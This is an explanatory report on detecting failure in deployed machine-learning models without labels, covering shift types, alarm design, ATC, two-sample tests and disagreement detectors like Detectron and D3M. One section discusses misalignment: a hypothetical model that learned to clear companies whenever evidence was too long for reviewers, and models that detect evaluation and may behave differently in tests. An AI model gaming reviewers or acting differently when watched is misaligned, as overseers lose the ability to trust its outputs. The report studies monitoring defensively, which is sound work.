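# Detecting AI failure after deployment without labels

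## What an alarm without labels has to do

Developers test a machine learning model before release on cases whose correct answers they know. Once the model is in use, correct answers are often unavailable, and the people who run it have to judge whether it still works without being able to mark its outputs. A *label* is the correct answer for one input, or a trusted verdict on one output. Label-free monitoring tries to detect failure without labels by comparing the model's current inputs and outputs with a record of both from a period when it demonstrably worked. An alarm should fire when the deployed model, called the *monitored model*, starts to fail, and should otherwise stay quiet.

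*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates, every 24 hours, whether a patient on a general medicine ward will die in hospital within the next two weeks. The study used the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. If a patient lives, the prediction can't be checked for two weeks, and the outcome takes longer still to reach the database. When the researchers simulated retraining, they used the previous 60 days of data to allow for delays in collecting and reporting outcomes. If the model goes wrong in the meantime, doctors keep receiving misleading risk scores. Even when the labels arrive, they can be misleading, because a warning that leads doctors to save a patient is recorded as a wrong prediction.

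*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers whether the company broke each law on a list. Waiting for the correct answers does not help much, because a court may never rule on most of these questions. A lawyer could check the model's answers by reading the same pages, but the model was meant to save that labor.

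### Why the labels are missing

In medicine, labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. These three problems leave the builder of an alarm in quite different positions.

Late labels create what Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls a blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, until customers notice charges they did not make, and can last months or years for clinical predictions. This delay can make an alarm that relies on labels useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a detector that fires when a mental-health classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, drops by more than 5%. The detector fired soon after the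 decline began when labels were instant, but with realistic delays it did not fire before the simulation ended. Once the late labels arrive, the hospital or bank can find out which of its label-free alarms were justified and adjust them.

Sometimes people are able to check an AI's work, but there is too much of it to check it all. *AI编程工具催生“代码大爆炸”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, estimates that an AI tool can write 1,000 lines of code in five minutes and that a person needs about 40 minutes to review them. One financial technology firm it describes went from 25,000 lines a month to 250,000 and built up a backlog of more than a million unreviewed lines. The software engineer Addy Osmani used to advise reviewing every line of generated code, but dropped that advice in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026). Research is going the same way. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating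 its own work*, reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every human day. Automatic tests can at least check code with little effort, though incompletely. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) points out that much work in healthcare and business has no such check and needs slow human or model judges. If the only obstacle is the effort of labeling, though, the user can still get labels for a few outputs, and a decent alarm helps to decide which ones.

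For some tasks, nobody can supply labels at all. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers overseers who cannot reproduce the reasoning they have to assess. Labels can also be unavailable when the model is no more capable than its overseers. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a task is unverifiable when the input does not settle which outputs are acceptable, because that depends on something about the evaluator that nobody has written down. Having many acceptable answers does not make a task unverifiable, since a checker can accept them all. Professional evaluators have trouble too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. Nobody can score an alarm for such work, even later, so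 its designers must tune it on other tasks and hope that the tuning carries over.

Behavior is *unverifiable*, for the purposes of monitoring, when nobody can check it in time, at acceptable cost, or at all.

### The parts of an alarm

An alarm has four parts. The *signal* is a number that can be computed without labels. The *reference data* show what values the signal takes while the model works. The *decision rule* sets how far the signal may differ from those values. The *response* is what people do when the signal exceeds that limit.

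Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, require the alarm's signal to differ between reference and deployment data if and only if the model has deteriorated. Real signals meet this requirement only under assumptions about what has changed, because the same unlabeled data can be consistent with both a model that is right and a model that is wrong.

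In the Toronto system, the signal was the probabilities that a classifier gave for its predictions. The reference data came from a sample of 10,000 patients. For the decision rule, Subasri and colleagues computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two samples and responds to differences in the whole distribution, not only in the average. In the simulated deployment, they computed it daily for the latest 14 days of patients, and the rule triggered an alarm when a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In response, they retrained the model on recent data, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals.

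A good signal is not enough if another part of the alarm is missing. In early March 2026 users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse, and they were right. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4, and on March 26 it introduced a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for an hour. But the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7 and fixed the bug on April 10. The company had an early signal but lacked a rule for separating it from ordinary complaints. Engineers also could not simply read the conversations to find out. During an earlier episode, in a passage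 that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explained that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to what users and the model had written.

The response to an alarm is the part that organizations most easily forget. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarizes workshops on monitoring that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Participants asked for performance baselines and for thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review. One participant found it unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly.

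### Which changes matter

Most alarms look for *distribution shift*, a change between the reference data and the data met in deployment. Write *x* for an input and *y* for its correct answer. The standard kinds of shift, in Dolin and colleagues' definitions, differ in what changes and what stays fixed:

- *Covariate shift*: the inputs change, but the chance of each answer given the input, P(*y* | *x*), does not. A ward starts to admit older patients, while a patient of a given age with given test results faces the same risk as before.
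- *Label shift*: some answers become more common, but the inputs that go with each answer look as they did. In winter more patients have flu, and flu has the same symptoms.
- *Concept shift*: the right answer for a given input changes. A model trained on COVID-19 patients from before the vaccines would badly overestimate the risk of death afterwards, an example from *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*. That article files the case under data shift, but if the model's inputs leave out vaccination, the same record now goes with a lower risk.

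The classification matters because some kinds of shift are harder to detect without labels. Covariate shift shows up in the inputs, and label shift usually shows up to some extent in both the inputs and the mix of the model's answers. Concept shift may show up in neither. Solozobov injected artificial changes into a set of about 590,000 card transactions and ran a combination of label-free monitors on them. The monitors detected covariate shift, and mixtures of shifts, in every time window tested. They missed concept shift completely when the inputs stayed the same. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to cause this kind of change by making their transactions look ordinary.

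But a visible shift may do no damage. A shift is *harmful* if it raises the model's error beyond a stated tolerance, and *benign* otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of each from hospital data, using models that again predict death within 14 days. They trained one model on records from before 2018 and ran it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly dropped, so an alarm in those years would have been a nuisance. They trained another on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients from outside that range, and its performance fell clearly.

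Dolin and colleagues therefore insist on two separate statistical tests, one for whether the data have changed at all and one for whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ (*M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ, where *M*₀ and *M*₁ are the model's performance before and after deployment). The second test needs labels, so a label-free alarm must rely on something like the first and use a signal that reacts mainly to changes that hurt performance. How important a change is to a clinician is a poor guide to whether it will hurt performance. When two of the Toronto hospitals replaced their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, with a more sensitive version, the detector found no shift. It did find one at another hospital when doctors changed how many BNP and D-dimer tests (blood tests for heart failure and for clots) they ordered. The model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a patient who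 dies above one who survives, then fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease.

### False alarms, power and delay

Three numbers describe how well an alarm performs. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it fires when nothing harmful has happened, over a stated period or number of tests. *Power* is the probability that it fires when something harmful has happened. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of inputs, between the harmful change and the alarm.

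Improving one of them usually costs something in another. Suppose a hospital runs a second model beside the monitored one and counts how often they give different answers. In the reference data they differ on 10% of patients, and after a harmful change they differ on 20%. The hospital checks the count at the end of each batch of patients. If patients are independent of one another and the change falls at the start of a batch, the binomial distribution gives these outcomes:

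| Batch size | Alarm fires at | False-alarm rate per batch | Power per batch | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 patients | 9 or more differences | 5.8% | 69% | 72 patients |
| 50 patients | 11 or more | 0.9% | 42% | 120 patients |
| 100 patients | 16 or more | 4.0% | 87% | 115 patients |
| 100 patients | 18 or more | 1.0% | 73% | 137 patients |

With batches of 50, raising the threshold from 9 to 11 removes five in six false alarms but lengthens the average delay by two thirds. Batches of 100 recover much of the lost power at about the same false-alarm rate, but no alarm can come before the hundredth patient, however severe the failure. These false-alarm rates are per batch, so false alarms accumulate over a year.

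In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, more inputs helped a detector on one dataset but did little on another. They set the false-alarm rate at 10% and gave several detectors 10, 20 or 50 inputs from data on which the model was known to do worse. On images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals, a detector that monitors the mix of the model's outputs fired in 16% of trials with 10 images, 38% with 20 and 87% with 50. On a new collection of everyday photographs, subtly different from those used in training, the same detector fired in 7%, 5% and 12% of trials, about as often as a detector firing at random 10% of the time. Its signal barely responded to the change, so more data helped little at these sample sizes. Their own method, which relies on disagreement between models, fired in 40%, 45% and 74% of trials on the same photographs.

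### Getting worse, or wanting something else

So far, failure has meant *degradation*, in which the model gets worse at its task. A model can also fail through *misalignment*, in which it pursues something other than what its developers or users asked for, and it may do so with great skill. Claude Code's trouble in the spring of 2026 was degradation, because the causes were a setting, a bug and later an instruction to be brief.

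The model that checks company records could have either fault. If companies start to file their accounts in a new format and the model overlooks violations as a result, its answers will probably drift from the pattern in the reference data, and a second model may well interpret the new format differently. An alarm could detect the drift or the disagreement. But if training rewarded the model for reports that reviewers approved, and it learned to clear a company whenever the evidence was too long for reviewers to read, it would have done so in testing too. The reference data would then contain the fault, and a comparison with deployment would show no change. A second model with the same training might have learned the same habit and would then give the same answers.

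Misalignment that first appears after release can produce a change, and an alarm may catch it if the signal happens to measure the affected behavior. However, Rao and colleagues note that some models have been found to detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests. If they do, reference data from those tests would not describe how they behave after release. The report lists drift as a problem of whether a system still functions and deceptive behavior as a security problem. This division seems right, because a monitor built for one gives little assurance about the other.

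### What to conclude when the alarm fires

Before release, a hospital has reason to trust its model because the model did well on test patients and the patients on the ward are like them. An alarm undermines the second part of that reasoning, so the test results are no longer good evidence that the model works, or at least that it works for patients like the recent ones. The alarm doesn't show that any particular prediction is wrong. Most of the scores in the batch that triggered it may be good, and a doctor who discarded them all could do more harm than the change in patients did.

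So the sensible response is usually to get new evidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest auditing performance more deeply, retraining the model, or running a shadow deployment, in which a replacement model runs alongside the current one without affecting decisions. In the hospital, the audit might mean following up a few hundred recent patients first. For the company records, it might mean paying a lawyer to read a few files in full.

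The absence of an alarm is evidence that the model is working only to the extent that the alarm would have fired if something were wrong. If a detector fires on 5% of harmful batches, the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence that the model is working. Evidence also becomes weaker over time, even when no alarm fires. Solozobov scored how well the available evidence supported continued use of a fraud model before the outcomes were known, and the score fell as the wait grew longer, even in runs where nothing had changed.

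## What unlabeled data can and cannot show about errors

A hospital still waiting for outcomes knows which patients came in this week, the model's prediction for each one and its confidence in that prediction. For the period before release, the hospital has the same information and the correct answers. With the right assumption, it can use all this to estimate this week's error rate. The unlabeled data can sometimes rule out an assumption, but they can't show that it is true.

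Let *P*₀(*x*, *y*) be the distribution of inputs and correct answers in the reference data, and *P*₁(*x*) the distribution of inputs in deployment. The error rate in deployment also depends on *P*₁(*y* | *x*), the probability that each answer is correct for a given input, which nobody can observe without labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method can identify the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data if and only if *P*₀(*x*, *y*), *P*₁(*x*) and the assumptions about the shift together leave only one possible *P*₁(*y* | *x*). Collecting more unlabeled data does not remove this requirement, because it applies even when *P*₀(*x*, *y*) and *P*₁(*x*) are known exactly.

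### Same inputs, opposite answers

Suppose a model answers yes or no for 1,000 patients and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. If the correct answers were all reversed but the records stayed the same, the model would give the same outputs and get 900 wrong. Its confidence in each answer and the share of patients for whom it answers yes would not change, and a second model trained on the old data would still disagree with it on the same patients. Every label-free statistic of the inputs and outputs would have the same value at 90% error as at 10%, so no alarm that uses only these statistics could tell the two situations apart. The same records fit any error rate, from 0% if every correct answer matches the model's output to 100% if none does.

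The general proof uses the same argument. If only one *P*₁(*y* | *x*) is possible, the error rate can be calculated from it and the unlabeled inputs. If two are possible, a classifier can be chosen that, wherever they differ, gives an answer that is less likely under one than under the other. Its error rate is then higher under the first, and the unlabeled data can't show which of the two is real. For a particular model, the two error rates may differ less or not at all, but the builder of an alarm can't assume this. The limit applies to disagreement methods such as Detectron and D3M, to the coverage guarantees of conformal prediction, and to methods that track an estimated error rate over time.

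Without labels, a change in the correct answers alone cannot be detected, and experiments confirm this. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, changed the correct answers in ten datasets while leaving the inputs alone. The accuracy of a model for tabular data fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the ten datasets, their detector's AUROC, here the probability that it ranks a changed batch as more suspicious than an unchanged one, stayed within 0.03 of its value when nothing had been changed. On the tenth, their sampling had slightly disturbed the inputs, and the detector reacted to that. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports exactly zero change in every label-free measure, in every time window.

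Pure concept shift of this kind may be uncommon, since whatever changes the right answers often changes the inputs too. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) calls this combination mixture drift and points out that a label-free test can detect it. But such a test responds only to the change in the inputs, which may be small even when the right answers change a lot.

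### Two explanations for the same fevers

Even a visible change in the inputs can mean different things. Suppose a model diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever. In the reference data, 20% of patients have flu, and fever occurs in 90% of patients with flu and 10% of those without it. The model is therefore wrong for 10% of patients, and 26% of patients have a fever. One week, the share with a fever rises to 50%.

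A hospital may see more patients with fevers because flu is spreading, while the share of flu patients who have fevers stays the same. This is called label shift. The increase may instead be covariate shift, in which a nearby clinic has begun sending over its patients with fevers, and they are as likely to have flu as the hospital's own patients with fevers.

| | Reference data | Flu spreads (label shift) | Clinic sends fevers (covariate shift) |
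|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 26% | 50% | 50% |
| Patients with flu | 20% | 50% | 36% |
| Model's error rate | 10% | 10% | 16.7% |

The hospital can see only the first row. A method that is right about one explanation will be wrong about the other.

Garg and colleagues make this point with a continuous measurement whose values follow a bell curve in each of two classes. The new data contain the same two curves in different proportions, which either kind of shift could have produced. They state that the two shifts imply different error rates for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. The rates are equal if the classes were equally common in the reference data and the classifier's cutoff lies halfway between the curves. The argument still holds because the rates differ for most other cutoffs.

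Unlabeled data can still rule out some explanations. If 95% of patients had a fever, label shift alone could not explain it, because only 90% would have a fever even if every patient had flu. Covariate shift is harder to exclude because it is consistent with any new mixture of inputs, as long as every kind of input also occurs in the reference data.

*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) illustrates what unlabeled data can contribute to training a classifier for new conditions. The learner knows that one of two features gives the right answer in both old and new data, but not which one. If only one feature works on the old data, those data are enough to identify it. If both work on the old data, but the new cases have familiar values on only one, unlabeled new cases are enough to choose between them. If the new cases have familiar values on both features and the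 two give opposite answers, the learner needs a few labels.

### What an assumption buys

Under covariate shift, the hospital can estimate the new error rate by *importance reweighting*. It goes back to the labeled reference cases and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common:

error in deployment = average over reference cases of [*P*₁(*x*) / *P*₀(*x*)] × 1(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*)

The last factor is 1 when the model *f* is wrong and 0 when it is right. In 1,000 reference patients, the fever model wrongly diagnoses flu in 80 patients with a fever and misses it in 20 without one. The share of patients with a fever has risen from 26% to 50%, so each of them counts 50/26 = 1.92 times. The share without a fever has fallen from 74% to 50%, so each of them counts 50/74 = 0.68 times. The weighted number of mistakes is 80 × 1.92 + 20 × 0.68, or about 167 in 1,000.

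Under label shift the weights are *P*₁(*y*) / *P*₀(*y*) instead. The hospital does not know how common flu is now, but it can calculate this from the share of patients with a fever. The share *q* with flu must satisfy 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.5, so *q* is 50%. Each flu patient then counts 2.5 times and each other patient 0.625 times, and the estimate is 100 mistakes in 1,000.

The ratio *P*₁(*x*) / *P*₀(*x*) is hard to estimate for real records, which have hundreds of features. If a kind of patient never appeared in the reference data, the ratio is undefined, and no weight can make up for the missing cases. Garg and colleagues tested a simple version that reweights cases only by the model's confidence. On photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with artificial blur, noise and similar damage, its accuracy estimates were off by 10 percentage points on average.

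Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) make a weaker assumption in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. They let the labels and a few features change together, and assume that the distribution of the remaining features, given those labels and features, stays the same. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, customers leave more often in some American states and less often in others, but within each state those who leave look much as they did before. This is neither pure label shift nor pure covariate shift. The model's new error can be identified if the stable features differ enough between the possible labels. The method can't work if too many features can change, because too little stays fixed. On real datasets with natural shifts, it reduced the error in estimating performance by up to 66% compared with standard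 approaches.

### Average Thresholded Confidence

Most classifiers produce a confidence score, and it would be convenient to read the error rate straight from it. If the average confidence is 90%, the error should be 10%. Unfortunately, models often stay confident when they meet unfamiliar data and begin to fail. *Average Thresholded Confidence* (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues proposed, does not take the scores at face value. It uses labeled validation data, a part of the reference data that the model did not train on, and has three steps:

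1. Measure the model's error rate on the validation data.
2. Find the confidence threshold *t* for which the share of validation cases below *t* equals that error rate.
3. Count the share of deployment cases below *t*. This is the estimated error rate.

Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 validation cases wrong, and exactly 100 of the 1,000 have a confidence below 0.72. The threshold is then 0.72. If 180 of 1,000 cases in deployment fall below it, the estimated error rate is 18%.

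Some cases below the threshold may be right, and some above it may be wrong. Of the 100 validation cases below the threshold, perhaps 60 were wrong and 40 right, with 40 more mistakes above it. The estimate works because the 40 correct answers below the threshold balance the 40 mistakes above it. ATC stays accurate in deployment only if this balance persists, and the balance can fail without any change in the confidence scores. Suppose the estimate of 18% was accurate until something outside the records, such as a new treatment, changed the right answer for 300 of the 820 patients whom the model had classified correctly. The real error rate would rise to 48%, but ATC's estimate would still be 18% because the inputs and confidence scores would be the same.

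In 2022 tests on natural variations of ImageNet, the version of ATC that uses entropy as its confidence score gave accuracy estimates that were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, while four other methods were off by 5.8 to 6.5. When the new data contained subgroups absent from training, such as unfamiliar dog breeds, its average error was between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset, and the other methods were off by 21 to 32. Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC is accurate in a simple model where only the reliability of one misleading feature changes. In the same model, it can overestimate accuracy if the clear-cut cases disappear.

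Later comparisons support ATC's lead over other confidence methods, but not its accuracy in general. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested ATC on 197 shifts in everyday and skin-lesion images. Its estimates were off by 4.4 points on average, while those of two other methods were off by 7.3 and 10.4. The training data contained many more examples of some classes than of others, which tends to make a model overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Using a separate threshold for each predicted class reduced ATC's average error to 3.5 points. But when the test data contained only the two rarest classes, the existing methods were off by 27 points on average, and versions with separate settings for each class were still off by 22.

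Error estimates were even less accurate for radar at sea. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained radar detectors on data from one hour and tested them on 70 other hours with different waves. They averaged within bands of true error first so that the many easy hours wouldn't dominate the result. On telling targets from waves, ATC was off by 27 points and simple reweighting by 32. The detectors remained confident when they were wrong, and both methods underestimated the error most when the detectors performed worst, which is when an operator would need the warning.

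Zang and colleagues' own two methods were off by only 2 to 4 points. They assume that the proportions of targets and waves are the same as in training. If an operator knows that 30% of echoes come from targets and the detector reports targets in 5%, at least 25% of its answers must be wrong. The methods apply the same reasoning to the detector's output probabilities. As Zang and colleagues acknowledge, they can't detect mistakes that leave the proportions intact, such as missing 100 ships and confidently reporting 100 waves as ships. The improvement comes from a stronger assumption, which may suit a fixed radar but would be dangerous for card fraud, where the proportion of fraud changes.

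### Tests that compare old data with new

Another approach tests only whether the data have changed, without estimating the error. A *two-sample test* compares a sample of reference data with a sample of recent data and computes how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if both came from the same distribution.

The maximum mean discrepancy, which the Toronto hospital system used, is the basis of the kernel two-sample test. A kernel *k* is a measure of similarity, for instance close to 1 for two nearly identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. The standard estimate, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) sets out, is

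MMD² = average *k*(old, old′) + average *k*(new, new′) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

The result is large when records resemble others in their own group, old or new, more than they resemble those in the other group. To check whether chance could explain a result that large, an analyst can repeatedly pool all the records, split them at random into two groups and redo the calculation.

A second way is to train a classifier to tell old records from new. The analyst mixes equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on half of the mixture and tests it on the rest. If the data have not changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time, so reliably better accuracy means that they have. Nobody has to label the records by hand, because their dates show which are old and which are new.

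The analyst can also compare the monitored model's outputs on new data with its outputs on the reference data, using either how often it gives each answer or the distribution of its probabilities. This comparison is unaffected by changes in features that do not change the outputs.

All these tests also raise alarms on shifts that do no harm. If a ward admits more 40-year-olds and fewer 50-year-olds, and the model errs on 5% of each group, the inputs change but the error rate doesn't. When *P*(*y* | *x*) is fixed, the error rate rises only if cases move toward inputs on which the model errs more often, but a test of the inputs responds to movement in any direction. More data make this problem worse. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) explains that the kernel test is universally consistent, meaning that with enough data it will detect any difference, however small. Tests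 on outputs have the same weakness. When flu spreads in the fever example, the share of flu diagnoses rises from 26% to 50%, but the error rate does not change.

Nguyen and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments, measured how often such tests fire on 14 real shifts, using batches of 128 cases and thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms when nothing changes. These are five of them:

| Dataset | Change in the model's accuracy | Kernel test fires | Output test fires |
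|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 points | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 points | 34% | 25% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 points | 100% | 24% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | −8.9 points | 100% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | −12.4 points | 68% | 89% |

Both tests fired every time on Adult Income, although the model had become more accurate. The kernel test fired in every trial on five of the seven shifts that did little or no damage. The output test fired less often on most of the seven, but still fired on at least a quarter of batches in nearly every case.

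Results from their own detector show that how easily a change is detected can have little to do with how much it reduces accuracy. When they changed how common each answer was, accuracy barely moved, but the detector's AUROC was 0.92 or higher on seven of ten datasets. It had missed almost every reversal of the correct answers on the same datasets.

### What a few labels add

Even a small number of labels can test an assumption that unlabeled data can't. In the ATC example, the estimated error was 18% and the real error was 48%. Suppose the hospital follows up 20 patients chosen at random and investigates the model if it was wrong about eight or more of them. The chance of an investigation is 83% if the real error is 48%, but less than 2% if it is 18%.

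*Just Ask Jev* (2026) compares two ways to adjust a detector of alignment failures in AI systems, one without labels and one with a few. With the default threshold, the detector's median F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected, was 0.706. Correcting for label shift without labels lowered the score to 0.690 or 0.571, depending on the starting assumption about how common failures are. Choosing the threshold with ten labeled items per benchmark instead raised the score to 0.793.

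If the hospital can't get even twenty labels, it has to choose its assumption based on what people know about where the data come from. The records can't show whether flu is spreading or the clinic has changed its referrals, but someone could call the clinic and ask.

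## Disagreement between models as a sign of failure

A hospital that doesn't yet know its patients' outcomes can compare its model's predictions with those of a second model. Suppose it trains two models to predict deaths from the records of patients aged 18 to 52, and both fit these records equally well. They predict almost the same risk for a 40-year-old, because the records contain thousands of similar patients. They may disagree about a 90-year-old, because the records contain no one near that age. One model may extend the slow rise in risk that it learned from younger patients, while the other extends a steeper one. If the two models begin to disagree more often, the hospital is probably admitting more patients whose risk can't be determined from the training data.

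When a deployed model and a second model give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, a deduction that logical consistency checks extend. But the wrong one may be the second model, and both may be wrong even when they agree. An alarm based on disagreement therefore depends on an assumption about how disagreement relates to error.

### From disagreement to error

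In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same neural network twice on the same data, changing only the randomness in the training process. They found that the rate at which the two versions gave different answers on unlabeled test inputs was close to the error rate.

Their explanation depends on calibration. Suppose the network is trained many times, and that for some set of inputs, 80% of the resulting networks answer A and 20% answer B. The networks are calibrated as a group if A is right for 80% of these inputs and B for 20%. A network chosen at random is then wrong on these inputs with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. Two networks chosen at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 32%.

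After a distribution shift, this equality can fail. If A is now the correct label for only half of such inputs and B for the other half, a randomly chosen network is wrong 50% of the time, but two networks still disagree only 32% of the time. The hospital can't check the calibration without labels, so it can't tell whether the estimate still holds.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper limit on the error instead of an estimate. They train a second model, a critic, to disagree with the monitored model as much as possible on the new data and as little as possible on the old. The limit is

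error in deployment ≤ error on reference data + (disagreement in deployment − disagreement on reference data)

If the monitored model has an error rate of 10% on the reference data, and the critic disagrees with it on 8% of reference inputs and 30% of new ones, the limit on its error rate on the new inputs is 10% + (30% − 8%) = 32%. The limit holds as long as the model's disagreement with the truth, which is its error rate, has not grown by more than its disagreement with the critic. The "almost" in the title refers to this condition, which can't be confirmed without labels.

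The real error rate can be 10% when the limit is 32%, because the critic may be wrong on all the new inputs where it disagrees. Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced the detector D3M in a 2025 paper, object that such limits produce many false alarms when a shift is harmless.

### Detectron: training a model to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) introduced Detectron. For each new batch of inputs, Detectron trains a second model to answer correctly on the original training data while contradicting the monitored model on the new batch. It raises an alarm if the second model disagrees with the monitored model significantly more often than a model trained the same way does on reference inputs.

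Suppose the new batch contains 20 patients much like those in the training data. A model that contradicts the monitored model on one of them will probably also get similar training patients wrong, so it may disagree on only three. If the 20 patients are all over 85 and no one in the training data is older than 52, the model can disagree on most of them without making any more mistakes on the training data. If three disagreements are normal, twelve would be a reason to raise an alarm.

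Detectron has to train a model every time it checks a batch, and it needs the original training data to do so. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records indefinitely for this purpose, and a small device may not have room to store the training data.

### D3M: drawing alternatives from one model

D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, avoids the extra training. Krishnan is an author of both methods. Instead of searching for a model that disagrees, D3M draws many alternative answers from the monitored model's own uncertainty. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the procedure has six steps:

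1. Train a neural network with a *Bayesian last layer*. An ordinary last layer gives each possible answer one score, which a function called softmax turns into a probability. The Bayesian layer gives each answer a bell curve of plausible scores. The main answer is the one with the highest probability, averaged over those scores.
2. Draw a batch of *m* inputs, with replacement, from reference data that the network did not train on, and record the main answer for each.
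3. For each input, draw *K* alternative answers. Each time, take scores from the bell curves, divide them by a number τ called the temperature, convert them into probabilities and pick an answer at random according to those probabilities.
4. Arrange the alternatives in *K* lists, each with one answer per input. Calculate the disagreement rate between each list and the main answers, and keep the highest of the *K* rates.
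5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times to find out which values are normal.
6. In deployment, collect *m* new inputs, calculate the same maximum and fire if it is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the reference values. With α = 10%, this is roughly the value that one reference batch in ten reaches.

If *ȳᵢ* is the main answer for input *i* and *ŷᵢ*⁽ᵏ⁾ the answer in list *k*, the signal is

φ = max over *k* of (1/*m*) Σᵢ 1(*ŷᵢ*⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ *ȳᵢ*)

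In the experiments, *K* was 5,000 and the researchers calculated 1,000 reference values, although the threshold hardly moved after the first 50. No step after the first needs labels, and the steps after the fifth need no data except the new inputs. The Bayesian layer lowered the model's accuracy by at most two percentage points compared with an ordinary layer.

D3M's calibration (steps 2 to 5) also takes little computation. On a set of tissue images, it took 0.74 quadrillion arithmetic operations, compared with more than 11 quadrillion for Detectron. Training the monitored model took 12 quadrillion in both cases.

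### A batch of twenty patients

Suppose a D3M model gives yes-or-no answers for 20 patients, with a confidence of 75% in each answer, and the temperature is 1. Each alternative answer then differs from the main one with a probability of 25%, because D3M draws it from the same probabilities that, on average, gave the model its confidence. With four lists of alternatives, the numbers of disagreements might be:

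| | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference batch | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 35% |
| New batch | 8 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 50% |

To set the threshold, the hospital repeats the first row many times. By the binomial distribution, the highest of the four counts is at least 9 in 15% of reference batches and at least 10 in 5%, so the 90% quantile is 9. Because D3M fires at or above the quantile, its false-alarm rate would be 15%, although α is 10%. To keep the rate below 10%, the hospital has to raise the threshold to 10.

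Now suppose that unfamiliar patients reduce the model's confidence to 60%. The alarm fires on 87% of such batches with a threshold of 9, and on 67% with a threshold of 10. The new batch in the table triggers the alarm at either threshold. Small batches allow only a coarse choice of threshold because the rate moves in steps of 5 points with 20 inputs and 10 points with 10 inputs.

Unlike Detectron, D3M draws the alternative answers for each patient separately, so together they do not come from a coherent second model. At temperature 1, the chance of disagreement on each patient is one minus the model's confidence. The signal depends on the inputs only through these confidences, so D3M is closely related to confidence methods such as ATC. The Bayesian layer helps if it makes the model less confident on unfamiliar patients. If the model is confidently wrong about them, the alternatives will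 mostly repeat its answers.

### Results on three benchmarks

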